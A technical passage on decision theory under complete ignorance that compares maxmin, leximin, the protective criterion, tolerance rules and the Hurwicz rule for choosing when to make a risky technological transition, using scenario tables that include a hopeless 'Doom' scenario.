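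The same problem arises outside the study of catastrophes. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) describes a manager who assigns five tasks to five workers and wants the least satisfied worker to be as satisfied as possible. No assignment gives the first worker a satisfaction above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One assignment gives the five workers 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. Maxmin ranks the two equally, although the second is better for two workers and worse for none. Specialists call this the drowning effect. The first worker makes the assignments tie at 0.4, just as Doom makes the dates tie at zero.

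Maxmin can do worse still if there are infinitely many scenarios. *Characterizing Cautious Choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2005) gives a problem in which every option is optimal under maxmin even though, for each of them, another option is better in every state. The same can happen with dates. Suppose the background hazard is 1 percent a year and the scenarios cover every constant transition risk below 100 percent. Waiting ten years then lowers the success chance by about a tenth in every scenario, but the worst-case score, taken as the limit of ever worse scenarios, is zero with or without the wait. Leximin as defined here can't break the tie, because the list of success chances has no lowest entry to start from.

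### DiscriMin and the protective criterion

Another rule, *DiscriMin*, compares two dates at a time. It deletes every scenario in which both dates have the same success chance, then prefers the date with the higher minimum in the remaining scenarios. In the example, this removes Doom from every comparison and ranks the five dates in the same order as leximin, with year 40 first.

Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, studied the protective criterion, which Fortemps and Pirlot point out is the same as DiscriMin. Fiestras-Janeiro, Borm and van Megen (1996), in *Protective Behavior in Games*, define it in terms of sets. The criterion compares two options at the lowest payoff level at which they differ. One option is better if and only if the cases in which it falls that low, if any, are a proper subset of the other's. Cases in which both options have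 the same low payoff cancel out, just as DiscriMin deletes them.

Leximin counts the bad cases instead. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues call this version prudent, and they observe that it treats the cases as equally likely, which the protective version does not. In one of their examples, the first option yields 1.75, 1.25 and 1.75 in three cases, and the second yields 1.25, 1.75 and 1.25. Leximin ranks the first higher because it has one bad case and the second has two. The protective criterion ranks neither above the other, because the first option's bad case is not among the second's. Without probabilities, the first option's one bad case might be more likely than the second's two combined.

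The two rules can also disagree about when to make a transition. Suppose we replace Doom with the earlier pair of scenarios, in which every date was fatal in one or the other. Suppose also that, in each scenario, the chance of success is 90 percent on every date that isn't fatal.

| Scenario | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in year 15 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
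| Failure before year 20 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Easy | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 92.3% |
| Slow progress | 10.0% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 55.0% | 69.7% |
| Dangerous waiting | 70.0% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 43.1% | 20.1% |

Each date has exactly one zero, so leximin compares the same second-lowest entries as before and picks year 40. DiscriMin ranks year 10 above an immediate transition and year 40 above years 20 and 80, but it leaves the planner to choose between years 10 and 40. Those two dates differ in both new scenarios, so DiscriMin keeps both scenarios in the comparison, and the dates tie because each has a minimum of zero.

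These ties do not fit into a consistent ranking. An immediate transition ties with year 40, and year 40 ties with year 10, yet year 10 is better than an immediate transition. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, faults the protective criterion for this failure of transitivity, maxmin for violating dominance, and leximin for a ranking that can change if the planner splits one scenario into two.

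Leximin's decisiveness has a drawback in this example. A planner who thinks the catastrophe in year 15 is much more credible than the failure of early transitions has good reason to choose year 10. Leximin still recommends waiting 40 years, because it treats a zero in either scenario the same, however credible the scenario is. DiscriMin avoids this problem by leaving the choice between 10 and 40 years open, but that gives the planner little guidance.

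The disagreement can disappear if the planner can randomize. Fiestras-Janeiro and colleagues prove that in finite games where players can choose by lottery, the protective and prudent criteria select the same strategies. In the example, a society that tosses a fair coin between years 10 and 40 has a 45 percent chance of success in each of the two new scenarios. Its lowest chance is 40.4 percent, in Slow progress, while either date alone has a lowest chance of zero. A lottery does not help against exact Doom, because every date it could include is fatal in the same scenario.

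### Is a hopeless scenario irrelevant?

The case for disregarding Doom is that the choice of date can't make things better or worse there. If Doom is true, a society that planned for the other scenarios has lost nothing by it. A Bayesian can accept this argument too. Let d be the probability of Doom, with d less than one, and let V(T) be the average success chance of date T in the other scenarios, weighted by their probabilities given that Doom is false. Then

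expected success chance of date T = d · 0 + (1 − d) · V(T).

Doom makes success less likely, but the factor 1 − d is the same for every date, so the date with the highest V(T) is best whether Doom has a probability of 1 percent or 99 percent.

Even the axioms behind maxmin do not require a planner to choose a date by its payoff in Doom. The mathematician John Milnor derived maxmin from a set of axioms in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that the derivation assumes that the possible payoffs in different states overlap. In their example, one option pays 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, and another pays 1 and 10. Maxmin picks the second. But if every possible payoff in the bad state is lower than every possible payoff in the good state, a rule that ignores the bad state and picks the first option also satisfies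 Milnor's axioms. His symmetry axiom works by exchanging payoffs between states, which is impossible when the states have no possible payoffs in common.

Exact Doom fits this description, since its success chance is always zero and the model's other scenarios always have a positive one. A planner could therefore ignore Doom and apply maxmin to the rest without breaking Milnor's axioms, but the axioms don't require this. Puppe and Schlag note that ignoring the good states is equally consistent with the axioms, so someone who wants to base the choice on Doom can cite the axioms too.

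Treating such scenarios as irrelevant limits the choice of rules if the planner also wants to be neutral about how to divide the possibilities into scenarios. Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require a rule to satisfy a similar independence condition, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, and to give the same answer when a scenario is duplicated. They add a strong form of dominance, invariance to the scale of measurement, and transitivity for strict preferences but not necessarily for ties. Only three rules meet all these requirements: the protective criterion, an optimistic counterpart that they call hazardous, and a neutral rule that prefers one option to another only if both of the others do. In the table with exact Doom, the protective criterion picks year 40 and the hazardous one picks year 10. The neutral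 rule eliminates an immediate transition and year 80 but doesn't decide between years 10, 20 and 40. An earlier paper, *Complete ignorance and independence axiom* (1986), similarly found that Savage's condition is compatible with complete ignorance only for choosers who are purely optimistic, purely pessimistic or indecisive, none of whom strikes a steady compromise between good and bad cases.

A more serious objection is that the reasons for taking Doom seriously may also be reasons to change the relative weights of the other scenarios. If researchers find that they understand a technology much less well than they had thought, both Doom and Slow progress become more credible. Doom can be ignored in the Bayesian calculation only if the relative weights of the other scenarios stay the same. Suppose that if Doom is false, Easy has a probability of 20 percent, Slow progress 20 percent and Dangerous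 waiting 60 percent. The best of the five dates is then year 10. If the discovery that makes Doom more credible also swaps the weights of Slow progress and Dangerous waiting, the best date becomes year 80.

Leximin has no weights to adjust, so it can take account of such a discovery only if the planner revises the scenarios. If the planner can choose any date and concludes that research in Slow progress removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year instead of 2 percent, leximin's recommendation moves from year 32 to year 45. Maskin's condition allows this revision, because it applies only when a new scenario is added and the rest of the table stays the same. The objection therefore shows that a planner who adds Doom in response to new evidence should check the other rows of the table before applying leximin.

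Whether Doom is irrelevant also depends on what the planner counts as success and on the available options. If years of life before the catastrophe count, late dates do better in Doom, as in Bostrom's model, and leximin settles the choice at its first step. Doom also matters if the planner may refuse the technology altogether and counts surviving the next hundred years without it as a success. With a background hazard of 0.2 percent in Doom, refusal has an 82 percent chance of success there, compared with zero for every transition date. Its lowest chance in any of the four scenarios is 14 percent, in Dangerous waiting, so both maxmin and leximin recommend refusal. This standard makes refusal look safer than it is, because it ignores the background hazard after the hundred years. Even so, a planner who regards refusal as a real option can't ignore Doom on the grounds that every choice does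 equally badly there.

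## Where leximin breaks down: counting scenarios, near-ties and continuous ranges

Leximin gives each scenario one place in the sorted list, so its ranking can depend on how finely the planner divides the possibilities. Suppose an early date has a 60 percent chance of success in one scenario and 20 percent in another, and a late date has the same chances the other way round. Both sorted lists are 20, 60, so the dates tie. The planner then splits the second scenario into two rows because it could come about in two ways, though nothing new has been learned about the risks. The early date's list becomes 20, 20, 60 and the late date's becomes 20, 60, 60, so leximin ranks the late date higher. If the planner had split the first scenario instead, leximin would have ranked the early date higher.

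### When splitting a scenario matters

The choice of year 40 in the table with exact Doom doesn't have this weakness. At any level below 43 percent, year 40 falls short only in Doom. Every other date also falls short in Doom, and at some level below 43 percent it falls short in another scenario too. However many rows the planner splits each scenario into, the other date has all of year 40's bad rows and at least one more at that level. In general, a split cannot reverse leximin's ranking of two dates if the protective criterion also prefers one of them, because that criterion requires the preferred date's bad cases to be a proper subset of the other's.

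When the protective criterion leaves a tie, leximin's choice can depend on how finely the planner divides the scenarios. There was such a tie when Catastrophe in year 15 and Failure before year 20 replaced Doom, and leximin picked year 40. Suppose the planner divides the catastrophe into a nuclear war and a pandemic, both in year 15. Years 20, 40 and 80 then have two zeros each and the earlier dates have one, so leximin picks year 10. If the planner instead divides the early failures into accidents and misuse, leximin stays with year 40. The recommended delay thus differs by 30 years depending on whether the security experts or the engineers wrote the more detailed list.

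Other rules that count scenarios have the same problem, sometimes worse. When all four scenarios have the same probability, the best date is year 20. If the planner splits Slow progress into two rows and gives all five rows the same probability, the best date becomes year 80. Splitting Dangerous waiting instead makes it year 10. *Robust optimization criteria* (Coco, Solano-Charris and colleagues, 2014) proposes scoring each option by the number of scenarios in which no other option does better. An immediate transition, year 10 and year 80 each score two on that measure, but splitting Slow progress into two rows puts year 80 ahead.

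### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson proves that any rule that ignores such splits must violate some other condition. The table lists the five conditions that no rule can satisfy together, restated for dates, and the rules that violate each. One of these rules, *minimax regret*, has not appeared earlier. It compares each date with the best available date in each scenario and picks the date whose largest shortfall is smallest.

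| Condition | Requirement | Rules that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If two dates are the only options and differ only in that two scenarios exchange success chances, they are equally good, provided neither scenario is more probable than the other. | None of those below |
| Expansion consistency | Adding another date does not change how two dates compare. | Minimax regret |
| Transitivity | If one date is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. | Protective criterion |
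| Dominance | A date that is better in some scenario and worse in none is better. | Maxmin, Hurwicz, minimax regret |
| Invariance to splitting | Dividing a scenario into two identical ones makes no difference. | Leximin, equal probabilities |

The proof needs only the early and late dates above and a middle date that does well in the first scenario and in one half of the second.

| Date | First scenario | Second scenario, half A | Second scenario, half B |
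|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Late | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 20% |

1. Before the split, the early and late dates are mirror images, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Invariance to splitting means that they remain equally good once the second scenario has two halves.
3. By expansion consistency, adding the middle date doesn't change this.
4. If the late and middle dates are the only options, they differ only in that the first scenario and half B exchange success chances. By symmetry they are equally good, and by expansion consistency they remain so when the early date is available too.
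5. By transitivity, the early date is as good as the middle one. But the middle date is better in half A and no worse elsewhere, so by dominance it is better than the early one, which is a contradiction.

Gustafsson uses the theorem against the economist Ken Binmore, who rejects equal probabilities because they are sensitive to splitting. Binmore asks why a completely ignorant person should treat duplicates of one state as different but equally probable. Gustafsson replies that this objection would rule out every plausible rule along with equal probabilities.

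The proof uses symmetry twice, first between the two original scenarios and then between the first scenario and half B. A planner who thought the two original scenarios equally probable would consider the first more probable than half B alone, and could reject step 4. Only someone with no view about relative probabilities has to accept both steps. Gustafsson considers a related worry, that symmetry tacitly assumes equal probabilities, and replies that maxmin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule satisfy it without assigning equal probabilities in general. That answers the worry about symmetry as a condition on rules for complete ignorance, but it doesn't show that a planner facing a dangerous technology is completely ignorant.

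The alternative is to find a correct way of dividing the possibilities. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. War and pandemic would then count as two scenarios, because a stockpile of vaccines would help in only one. The test has to cover all possible options, because if it covered only the available ones, adding an option could change the number of states and therefore how the other options rank. Gustafsson admits that the number of states would then probably become enormous. A bet on a coin toss, for instance, is enough to divide any scenario in two. The list of states would no longer be arbitrarily short, but it may be endless.

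### Near-ties and tolerance

Leximin's second weakness appears when the date makes a slight difference in the doom scenario. If the planner replaces Doom with *Doom, slightly better late*, no two dates have the same lowest entry, so leximin never compares the second-lowest entries. It picks year 80, as maxmin does, for a gain of 1.5 points over year 40 in the doom scenario.

Mosquera and colleagues list leximin among the rules that violate continuity. In the late variant, leximin picks year 80 as long as research makes any progress, however little, but switches to year 40 when progress is exactly zero. Maxmin satisfies their version of continuity, but only because it permits every date, including year 80, when progress is zero.

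An obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a similar rule, the *lexicographic semiorder*, for choices between options with several attributes. It moves on to the next attribute unless the difference on the current one exceeds a threshold. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) explains that a strict lexicographic rule, by contrast, rejects an option that is slightly worse on the most important attribute even if it is much better on the next. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, build a general model of choice on Tversky's idea.

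For leximin, the planner can keep every date whose lowest entry is within a tolerance δ of the best, then compare the second entries of the remaining dates in the same way, and so on. Suppose δ is 4 percentage points. All five dates pass the first step, because their lowest entries differ by at most 3.3 points. Year 40 has the best second entry, 43.1 percent, followed by year 20 with 38.1. This gap exceeds the tolerance, so the rule again picks year 40. Any tolerance between roughly 1.5 and 5 points gives this result. With a smaller tolerance, the rule picks year 80. With a tolerance slightly above 5 points, it can't separate year 40 from year 20.

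The jump still occurs, but at a different point. If research in the doom variant removed 0.15 percent of the remaining risk each year instead of 0.05, the chance of success there would be 5.4 percent in year 40 and 9.6 percent in year 80. The gap would be just over 4 points, so the rule would pick year 80 again. Uncertainty about the scores is a reason to disregard small differences, but it doesn't give a natural threshold, and 4 points is a lot to disregard when the outcome is human survival.

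A tolerance also makes comparisons inconsistent. With δ at 2 points, the rule still selects year 40 from the original five dates. Suppose the planner then adds year 120 to the list.

| Date | Lowest (late variant of Doom) | Second-lowest (Dangerous waiting) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.8% | 43.1% |
| 80 years | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| 120 years | 4.6% | 9.1% |

Year 40 ranks above year 80 because their lowest entries count as tied and year 40 has the higher second entry. Year 80 ranks above year 120 for the same reason. But year 120 ranks above year 40, because its lowest entry is 2.8 points higher, too large a gap to count as a tie. "No worse than" is therefore not transitive, and each date is worse than one of the others.

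The step-by-step version avoids the circle by comparing all the dates at once, but adding a date that the rule doesn't choose can change its recommendation. Adding year 120 raises the best lowest entry to 4.6 percent, so year 40 drops out at the first step and the rule picks year 80 instead. A tolerance of 4 points avoids the problem in this case, but any positive tolerance allows circles when dates are compared in pairs. At 4 points, three dates with lowest entries of 0, 3 and 6 percent and second entries of 60, 50 and 40 percent are enough to form one.

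### Lexicographic robustness

Operations researchers have developed a different tolerance rule. Kalaï, Lamboray and Vanderpooten (2012), in *Lexicographic α-robustness*, present it as an alternative to worst-case rules, which they consider too conservative. Their tolerance, α, is written δ here because it is unrelated to the alpha of the Hurwicz rule. Kalaï and Lamboray (2007), in *Robustness in OR-DA*, define the rule for costs. Restated for success chances, it sorts each date's chances from worst to best and finds the highest chance that any date achieves at each rank. It then keeps the dates whose chances are within δ of the highest at every rank.

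With the late variant of Doom in the set, the ideal list is 3.3, 43.1, 70.0 and 98.3 percent. Year 40 matches it at the second rank but falls 15.0 points short at the third, where an immediate transition scores 70.0. Year 20 is never more than 10.4 points short, and every other date is at least 17 points short at some rank. No date therefore qualifies at a tolerance of 4 points. Only year 20 qualifies at 10.4 points, and year 40 also qualifies at 15.0.

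This rule is less fragile than leximin, because exact Doom gives the same thresholds as the late variant. But it doesn't restore leximin's answer. A large shortfall in the third-worst case can disqualify a date however well it does in the second-worst, so the rule lacks the strict priority for worse cases that defines leximin.

Kalaï and Lamboray study what happens as the tolerance grows. Once it is large enough for every possible shortlist to contain at least one acceptable option (about 15 points in the example), comparing options in pairs gives the same result as comparing them all at once. Strict preferences then never form a cycle, but two options that tie can still rank differently against a third. Take three options with sorted costs of 6, 3, 3, then 4, 4, 4, and finally 5, 2, 2, and a tolerance of 1. The third option beats the second and the second beats the first, yet the third and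 the first tie.

Kalaï and Lamboray also compare their rule with a stricter one that measures each shortfall within a single scenario instead of between sorted lists. With the smallest tolerance that leaves any option, the stricter rule selects the same options as minimax regret. Among the five original dates, it selects year 40, whose largest shortfall is 26.9 points, in Dangerous waiting. Exact Doom does not affect this result because no date can fall short of another there. However, the regret comparison between two dates may change when a third becomes available, as Gustafsson's list indicates.

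### When there is no second-worst case

So far the list of scenarios has been finite. Suppose instead that the planner applies leximin to a set of priors containing every mixture of Doom with the other scenarios. The worst prior puts 100 percent on Doom, so every date has an expected success chance of zero under it. The planner should then compare dates under the next-worst prior, but there isn't one. A prior that puts 99 percent on Doom is better than the worst prior, one that puts 99.9 percent on it lies between the two, and so on without end. After the planner removes the worst prior, the remaining expected success chances are all positive but come arbitrarily close to zero at every date. Mosquera and colleagues also note technical difficulties in defining leximin with infinitely many states.

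Dividing the range into small steps produces a list that leximin can use, but the result depends on which quantity the steps measure. Starting from the original three scenarios and exact Doom, the planner might proceed in any of these ways.

| What varies in small steps | Source of the first entry above the exact tie | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each scenario, in steps of 1 point | 99% Doom, 1% the worst other scenario | year 40 |
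| ρ in Doom, in steps of 0.05 points, with λ at 0.2% | *Doom, slightly better late* | year 80 |
| q in Doom, in steps of 1 point, with λ at 5% | *Doom, slightly better early* | now |

Finer steps make the decisive differences smaller but leave all three answers unchanged. Shrinking the steps to zero doesn't single out a correct answer, because each way of approaching Doom has its own second-worst case.

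### A cap on the weight of doom

For mixtures, the planner can avoid the problem without leximin by limiting how much probability a prior may give to Doom. Let 1 − ε be the cap, with ε above zero, and let the set contain every prior that respects it. Write L(T) for the lowest success chance of date T over the scenarios other than Doom. As before, a prior that gives Doom the probability d yields an expected success chance of (1 − d)·V(T), where V(T) is the average over the other scenarios. The cap keeps 1 − d at or above ε, and V(T) is at least L(T). The prior that gives Doom exactly 1 − ε and the worst other scenario the remaining ε reaches both limits. Hence

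lowest expected success chance of date T = ε · L(T).

Since ε multiplies every date's score equally, maxmin ranks the dates as it did before Doom entered the set.

| Highest probability allowed for Doom | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.38% | 0.43% | 0.20% |
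| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Year 40 ranks first for every ε above zero, even one in a million. If the planner can choose any date, year 32 is again best. A similar cap on risk resolves the earlier case with a 1 percent background hazard and scenarios covering every constant transition risk below 100 percent. If the risk can't exceed 1 − ε, the worst-case score is ε·e^(−0.01T), which is highest for an immediate transition.

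The size of the cap matters if doom is only nearly certain. Year 80 is better than year 40 if the late variant is more than about 15 times as probable as Dangerous waiting, so maxmin picks year 40 only if ε is above about 6 percent. For example, it picks year 40 if the probability of the doom variant is capped at 90 percent, but year 80 if the cap is 95 percent.

### What could justify a cap

The planner needs a single ceiling, below 100 percent, on the probability of Doom across all admissible priors. Without one, the set could contain priors of 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on, approaching 100 percent, and the lowest expected chance of success would be zero at every date even though no prior puts Doom at 100 percent. Assuming a ceiling is a judgment about probability, which the planner was trying to avoid, but it is a much weaker judgment than choosing a single prior. With exact Doom,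 the planner doesn't have to say where the ceiling lies.

Doom implies failure at every date, so it can't be more probable than the failure of an early transition, which some published forecasts estimate. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe in a fast sprint to advanced AI at 75 percent. A planner who accepts that as the highest credible figure can cap the probability of Doom at 75 percent, which is low enough to select year 40 even with the late variant. MIRI's figure is "upward of 90 percent", with no upper limit given. The late variant still selects year 40 if that means 92 percent, but selects year 80 if it means 97 percent, so disagreement among pessimists affects the choice of date more than their disagreement with optimists does.

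Another way to justify a cap, without singling out Doom, is to apply it to every scenario, so that no prior may give any of the four more than a fixed share of the probability. A cap of 100 percent is ordinary maxmin, with its tie, and a cap of 25 percent allows only equal probabilities, under which year 20 is best. Year 40 is best at every cap from about 31 percent up to, but not including, 100. However, this result depends on how the planner divides the scenarios. If Doom is split into two rows, each capped at 60 percent, the two can together take all the probability, and the tie returns. A cap on Doom as a whole avoids this, but then the planner again needs evidence about Doom in particular.

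The evidence has to be even stronger if the planner may refuse the technology and counts a century of survival without it as success. Refusal scores 13.5 percent in its worst case, Dangerous waiting, whatever the cap on Doom. Year 40 scores 43.1 percent of ε, so it beats refusal only if ε exceeds 31 percent. A planner who caps Doom at 75 percent would rank year 40 first among the five dates but still prefer refusal.

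## The Hurwicz rule and why alpha drops out under an exact tie

When the worst cases tie, leximin turns to the next-worst scenario. The Hurwicz rule takes account of the best scenario instead. It gives each date the score

H(T) = α·m(T) + (1 − α)·M(T)

and picks the date with the highest score. Alpha is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 it is maximax. It appeals to planners who find maxmin too cautious but have no probabilities, because they can state their degree of caution in a single number. With exact Doom in the set, however, every alpha below 1 selects the same date.

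### Where the rule came from

Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in February 1951, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago. Richard Pettigrew recounts the history in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Hurwicz was mainly interested in a wider family of rules, which judge an option only by its best and worst outcomes. Such a rule might, for example, let the weights on those outcomes depend on the gap between them. Hurwicz published a first set of conditions that lead to this family in late 1951. The economist Kenneth Arrow later helped to simplify them, and the two presented the new version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972).

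Arrow and Hurwicz studied complete ignorance, where nothing distinguishes one state of the world from another. In the theories of subjective probability that Savage and others developed, ignorance can only mean assigning equal probability to every state on a fixed list. Arrow and Hurwicz wanted a criterion that did not presuppose such a list. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the axioms behind several rules of this kind and found conditions that single out the version with a fixed alpha.

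In 2004 the economists Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci extended the rule to sets of priors. m(T) is then the lowest expected success chance over the set, and M(T) is the highest. As with maxmin, nothing changes if the set contains every mixture of the scenarios. Stoye (2011) gives axioms for the Hurwicz rule in a setting close to the timing problem. There, each model of the world supplies objective probabilities, just as each scenario supplies a success chance, but the models themselves have no probabilities.

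Hurwicz, Milnor and Maskin make alpha the weight on the best case, but the formula above makes it the weight on the worst case, as does *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010). Pettigrew's follow-up post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), describes alpha as the weight on the worst case, but its formula puts alpha on the best case. Confusing the two conventions can change the recommendation: without Doom, an alpha of 0.9 selects year 40 if it applies to the worst case and year 20 if it applies to the best.

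### Why only the best and worst cases can count

Hurwicz showed that harmless-looking conditions lead to ignoring everything between the extremes, even though doing so may seem arbitrary. Pettigrew gives a simplified version with four conditions. Three are transitivity, symmetry between scenarios and invariance to splitting, much as in Gustafsson's theorem. The fourth is a weaker form of dominance. A date that does at least as well as another in every scenario must be at least as good, but it has to be better only if it does better in every scenario.

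Pettigrew's proof uses only three scenarios. Suppose the chances of success in these scenarios are 0, 10 and 90 percent for one date, and 0, 60 and 90 percent for another.

1. Start with two scenarios. A date with chances of 0 and 90 percent is as good as one with 90 and 0, because only the order differs.
2. Split the second scenario in two. The chances are now 0, 90, 90 for one date and 90, 0, 0 for the other, and the dates are still equally good.
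3. Since the order makes no difference, 90, 0, 0 is as good as 0, 0, 90. Therefore 0, 0, 90 is as good as 0, 90, 90.
4. The date with 0, 10, 90 is at least as good as 0, 0, 90 and no better than 0, 90, 90. Those two are equally good, so it is as good as both. The same holds for the date with 0, 60, 90, so the two dates tie.

The middle chance can thus be anything from 0 to 90 percent without affecting the date's rank. A date is also better than another if its worst and best chances are both higher, because we can replace each date's middle chance with its worst chance without changing its rank, and the first date is then better in every scenario.

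The tie in step 4 is uncomfortable because the date with 60 percent in the middle dominates the one with 10 percent. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* uses a pair of options with this structure to show that the four conditions become inconsistent if a dominating option must always be strictly better. Gustafsson turned the same conflict into an impossibility theorem.

A similar result holds without a table of scenarios. Ben Larbi and colleagues prove it for choosers who know only which outcomes each option could have, not which outcomes of different options would occur in the same state. They assume that removing some options doesn't change the ranking of the rest. They also assume that if every outcome of one option is better than every outcome of another, adding the same outcome to both can't reverse their order. These two assumptions already imply that only each option's best and worst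 outcomes count.

### How Milnor obtained a fixed alpha

Many rules use only the best and worst outcomes, including maxmin, maximax and a rule that compares worst cases and breaks ties by the best case. To obtain a fixed alpha, Milnor's theorem, as Maskin states it, requires a complete ranking and adds continuity and linearity. Linearity means that the choice stays the same if we multiply every outcome by the same positive number or add the same amount to each.

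Consider a date with a success chance of 100 percent in its best scenario and 0 percent in its worst. By continuity, some chance h is such that the planner would find a date offering h in every scenario equally good. Linearity extends this answer to all other dates. Multiplying the outcomes by M − m and then adding m shows that a date with extremes m and M is as good as one that offers

m + h·(M − m) = (1 − h)·m + h·M

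in every scenario. Setting α = 1 − h gives the Hurwicz rule. A planner with an alpha of 0.9 would therefore exchange the all-or-nothing date for one that guaranteed a 10 percent chance of success.

Linearity is a reasonable assumption for success chances, since multiplying them all by the same positive factor or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the relative sizes of their differences. Continuity is less essential. Maskin shows that if we replace it with a weak form of dominance, which it would otherwise supply, the planner still chooses among the options that some fixed alpha allows but may break ties between them. The rule that compares worst cases first and then best cases is an example with α = 1.

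### How an exact tie removes alpha

With exact Doom in the set, m(T) is zero at every date, and the score becomes

H(T) = (1 − α)·M(T).

If alpha is below 1, the factor 1 − α is positive and the same for every date, so the rule selects the date with the highest best-case score. If alpha is 1, every score is zero and all the dates tie. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| Alpha and set of scenarios | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Choice |
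|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, without Doom | 18.8 | 33.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 27.3 | year 40 |
| α = 0.5, with Doom | 49.0 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 46.2 | year 10 |
| α = 0.9, with Doom | 9.80 | 9.83 | 9.78 | 9.60 | 9.23 | year 10 |
| α = 0.99, with Doom | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.923 | year 10 |
| α = 1, with Doom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

A planner with an alpha of 0.9 is very cautious and waits 40 years when Doom is excluded. Adding Doom, the most pessimistic scenario possible, cuts the wait to 10 years, the same as a pure optimist's. If the planner can choose any date, adding Doom moves the recommendation from year 32 to year 7, the best date in Easy.

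The planner's caution affects the choice only through differences between worst cases. Without Doom, moving from year 40 to year 10 lowers the worst-case score by 17.3 points. At α = 0.9, this subtracts 15.6 points from the total, while the improvement in the best case adds only 0.2. Once Doom is in the set, both years have the same worst-case score, so year 10 scores higher by 0.2 points.

The common worst case need not be zero. If every date has the worst-case score c, then H(T) = αc + (1 − α)·M(T), and the constant αc doesn't affect the ranking. Including the scenario with a 5 percent chance of success at every date therefore also moves the choice from year 40 to year 10.

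No rule in Hurwicz's family can rank year 40 strictly above year 10 when Doom is in the set. The family's four conditions imply that if two dates have the same worst case, the one with the higher best case is at least as good. The rule that compares worst cases and then best cases picks year 10, because the worst cases tie at zero. A planner who sets alpha to 1 and looks for a tiebreaker within the family therefore gets the optimist's date, while leximin picks year 40.

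A planner who thought Dangerous waiting more credible than Slow progress could defend choosing year 10. Compared with year 40, it raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points in Dangerous waiting and lowers it by 29 in Slow progress. But the Hurwicz rule does not use these differences, and picks year 10 only because its chance of success in Easy is about 2 points higher.

Alpha matters again if some option avoids the tie. Suppose again that the planner may refuse the technology and counts a century of survival without it as success. Refusal has a worst case of 13.5 percent, in Dangerous waiting, and a best case of 90.5 percent, in Easy. At α = 0.9, refusal scores 21.2 and year 10 scores 9.8. At α = 0.1, refusal scores 82.8 and year 10 scores 88.4. Alpha then determines whether the society makes the transition, but it still doesn't affect the date.

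### What the rule gives up

Doom can change the choice under the Hurwicz rule because the rule violates Maskin's independence condition, which leximin satisfies. But the Hurwicz rule does not share leximin's problem with splitting, because dividing a catastrophe into a nuclear war and a pandemic changes neither the lowest nor the highest success chance of any date.

No rule that meets Hurwicz's four conditions can satisfy independence as well. Take three dates with these success chances.

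| Date | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 80% |

Suppose we add a scenario in which every date fails. All three dates then have a worst case of zero, and B has a higher best case than A, so B is at least as good as A. If we instead add a scenario in which every date succeeds, all three have a best case of 100 percent, and A has a higher worst case than B, so A is at least as good as B. Independence requires that neither addition change the original ranking, so A and B must be equally good. The same argument makes B and C equally good, and by transitivity A and C are too, even though C is better than A in both original scenarios.

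One way out is to give up the transitivity of ties. The three rules that Congar and Maniquet found do this, which lets them combine independence with indifference to duplicated scenarios. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, also assume that redescribing the states should not affect the choice, and conclude that ties cannot be transitive. Under their criteria, the choice depends mostly on the best and worst cases, but the scenarios in between can have some influence.

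Ben Larbi and colleagues show a similar reversal by adding the same bad outcome to two options. The rule that compares worst cases, then best cases if those tie, ranks an option with the better worst case above one with the better best case. If the added outcome is worse than any the options had before, their worst cases tie and the ranking reverses. Years 40 and 10 are such a pair, and Doom is the added outcome.

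Adding a hopeless scenario can even make the planner stop hedging. Suppose there are only two scenarios: either a catastrophe strikes in year 15, or any transition before year 20 fails. At α = 0.9, years 10 and 40 each score 9 points, because each has a 90 percent chance of success in one scenario and none in the other. A coin toss between them scores 45, so the planner should toss the coin. If the planner then adds Doom, each date still scores 9, but the coin toss scores only 4.5, because its worst case is now zero and its best case is half that of either date. The planner should now choose a single date, although the coin toss works just as well as before in the two scenarios where success is possible. This happens at every α between one half and 1.

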